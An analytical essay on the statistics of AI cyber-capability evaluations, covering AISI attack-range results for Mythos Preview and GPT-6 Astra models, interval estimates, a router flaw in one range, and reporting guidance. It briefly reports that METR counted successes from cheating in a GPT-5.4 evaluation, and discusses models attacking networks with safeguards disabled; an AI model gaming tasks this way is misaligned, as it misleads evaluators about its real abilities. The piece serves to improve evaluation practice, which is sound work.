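A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to carry out a long attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI also gives the number of attempts and the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

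The average doesn't show the difference between complete and incomplete runs. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for the completion rate is wide, from 11% to 60%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed the range in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. This is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

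AISI's charts show the average number of steps with a band from the worst run to the best. This band tends to widen as runs are added, unlike a confidence interval, which readers could mistake it for. If runs are independent, the chance that another run falls inside the band is about (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 67% for five runs and 88% for 15. On one chart, several models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so the widths of their bands below and above that budget are not comparable.

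Another chart, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, shows ten-run averages except where a line is labeled "best attempt." The label is essential because a best attempt can't be compared with an average. AISI also discloses that it retried a task a few times when the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused. This is reasonable for measuring what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but the resulting success rate excludes some refusals that a user would encounter.

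AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, and calculates intervals for these estimates by resampling both tasks and runs. It also discloses that it has little data on the longest tasks, since only six take an expert eight hours or more.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), AISI reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved its hardest range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault. If the runs are independent, the lower 95% limits on the success probability are 78% and 76%. Counting the lost run as a failure would reduce the second limit to 66%, so disclosing that run lets readers see that excluding it doesn't change the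 main conclusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. The strength of that result depends on the number of attempts. Zero successes in 12 attempts would put the upper limit on its success rate at 22%, while zero in three would put it at 63%.

All of these runs took place on one network, which had a flaw. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. The 23 successes are strong evidence that the models can take over this network with that access, but little evidence of how often they would succeed on a different network or without the flaw. AISI plans to test separate starting positions inside and outside the network.

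AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is fair for this setup, where better tools or larger budgets could improve the models' performance. But the result is not a floor for attacks on real networks, which may have defenders watching and no such flaw.

The same article reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours. The shorter time is probably from the fastest run. Reporting both the median and the range makes such confusion less likely.

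### Published guidance

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the model and harness, the safeguards, how they drew out the model's abilities, and the budget, including tokens, time, cost and the number of attempts or retries. OpenAI also asks them to report how they checked for cheating, refusals and broken tasks, and how those cases affected the score. In one of the playbook's examples, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about six once successes from cheating no longer counted.

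In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly recommend reporting results at attempt budgets fixed in advance. When they reviewed attacks, they recorded the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. If the budget or the judge was unclear, they did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence. Readers of system cards could apply the same rule.

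Both sources agree that a success rate means little without its budget and scorer. The playbook doesn't discuss correlation between attempts or ask for intervals or success counts for each task. An evaluator could follow all of its advice and still present 100 copies of one attack as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Fixing the budget in advance, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend, doesn't prevent this, because a budget of 100 attempts could cover one prompt sent 100 times or 100 different prompts. Miller's advice to group related questions when calculating a standard error comes closest to addressing correlation, but evaluators would also need to group attempts by session, participant and attack strategy.

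Researchers often don't follow even the simpler advice. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Cost, clutter and sensitive details

Most of the checklist takes almost no extra work, because the counts, budgets and exclusions are already in the logs. Checking successes by hand takes longer. At half an hour per transcript, reading the 86 apparent successes in the invented evaluation would take 43 hours. An evaluator who doesn't have that much time can check a random sample and report its size.

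The cost objection is stronger when readers demand more data. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per run, another dozen runs on Zero Energy would cost about $5,000. But the range took five months to design, build and secure, so evaluators can't easily produce 40 like it. They can still report a wide interval or state that the result applies to a single network.

Clutter is also a reasonable concern, since Anthropic's September card already has more than 200 pages. The main text needs only the target quantity, *k*, the interval and whether safeguards were on. The rest can go in an appendix or a data file. If there is room for one more item, it should be the success count for each task, which took one sentence in the invented example.

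Evaluators can publish success counts under random task labels without revealing the vulnerabilities or the attacks. This addresses the most serious objection to reporting details, which is that they could help attackers. Irregular withheld technical information about the vulnerabilities GPT-6 Astra found because some may still exist in deployed systems, and OpenAI makes its reporting advice subject to security and confidentiality.

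Random labels protect less when a test has only a few tasks and the evaluator has described them publicly, because readers may guess which label belongs to which task. Publishing success rates for named attack strategies is even riskier, because an attacker can use them to choose where to begin. In these cases, the evaluator can publish the overall result with an interval calculated using the correct grouping, and give the full log to the developer and an independent auditor who can confirm the calculation.
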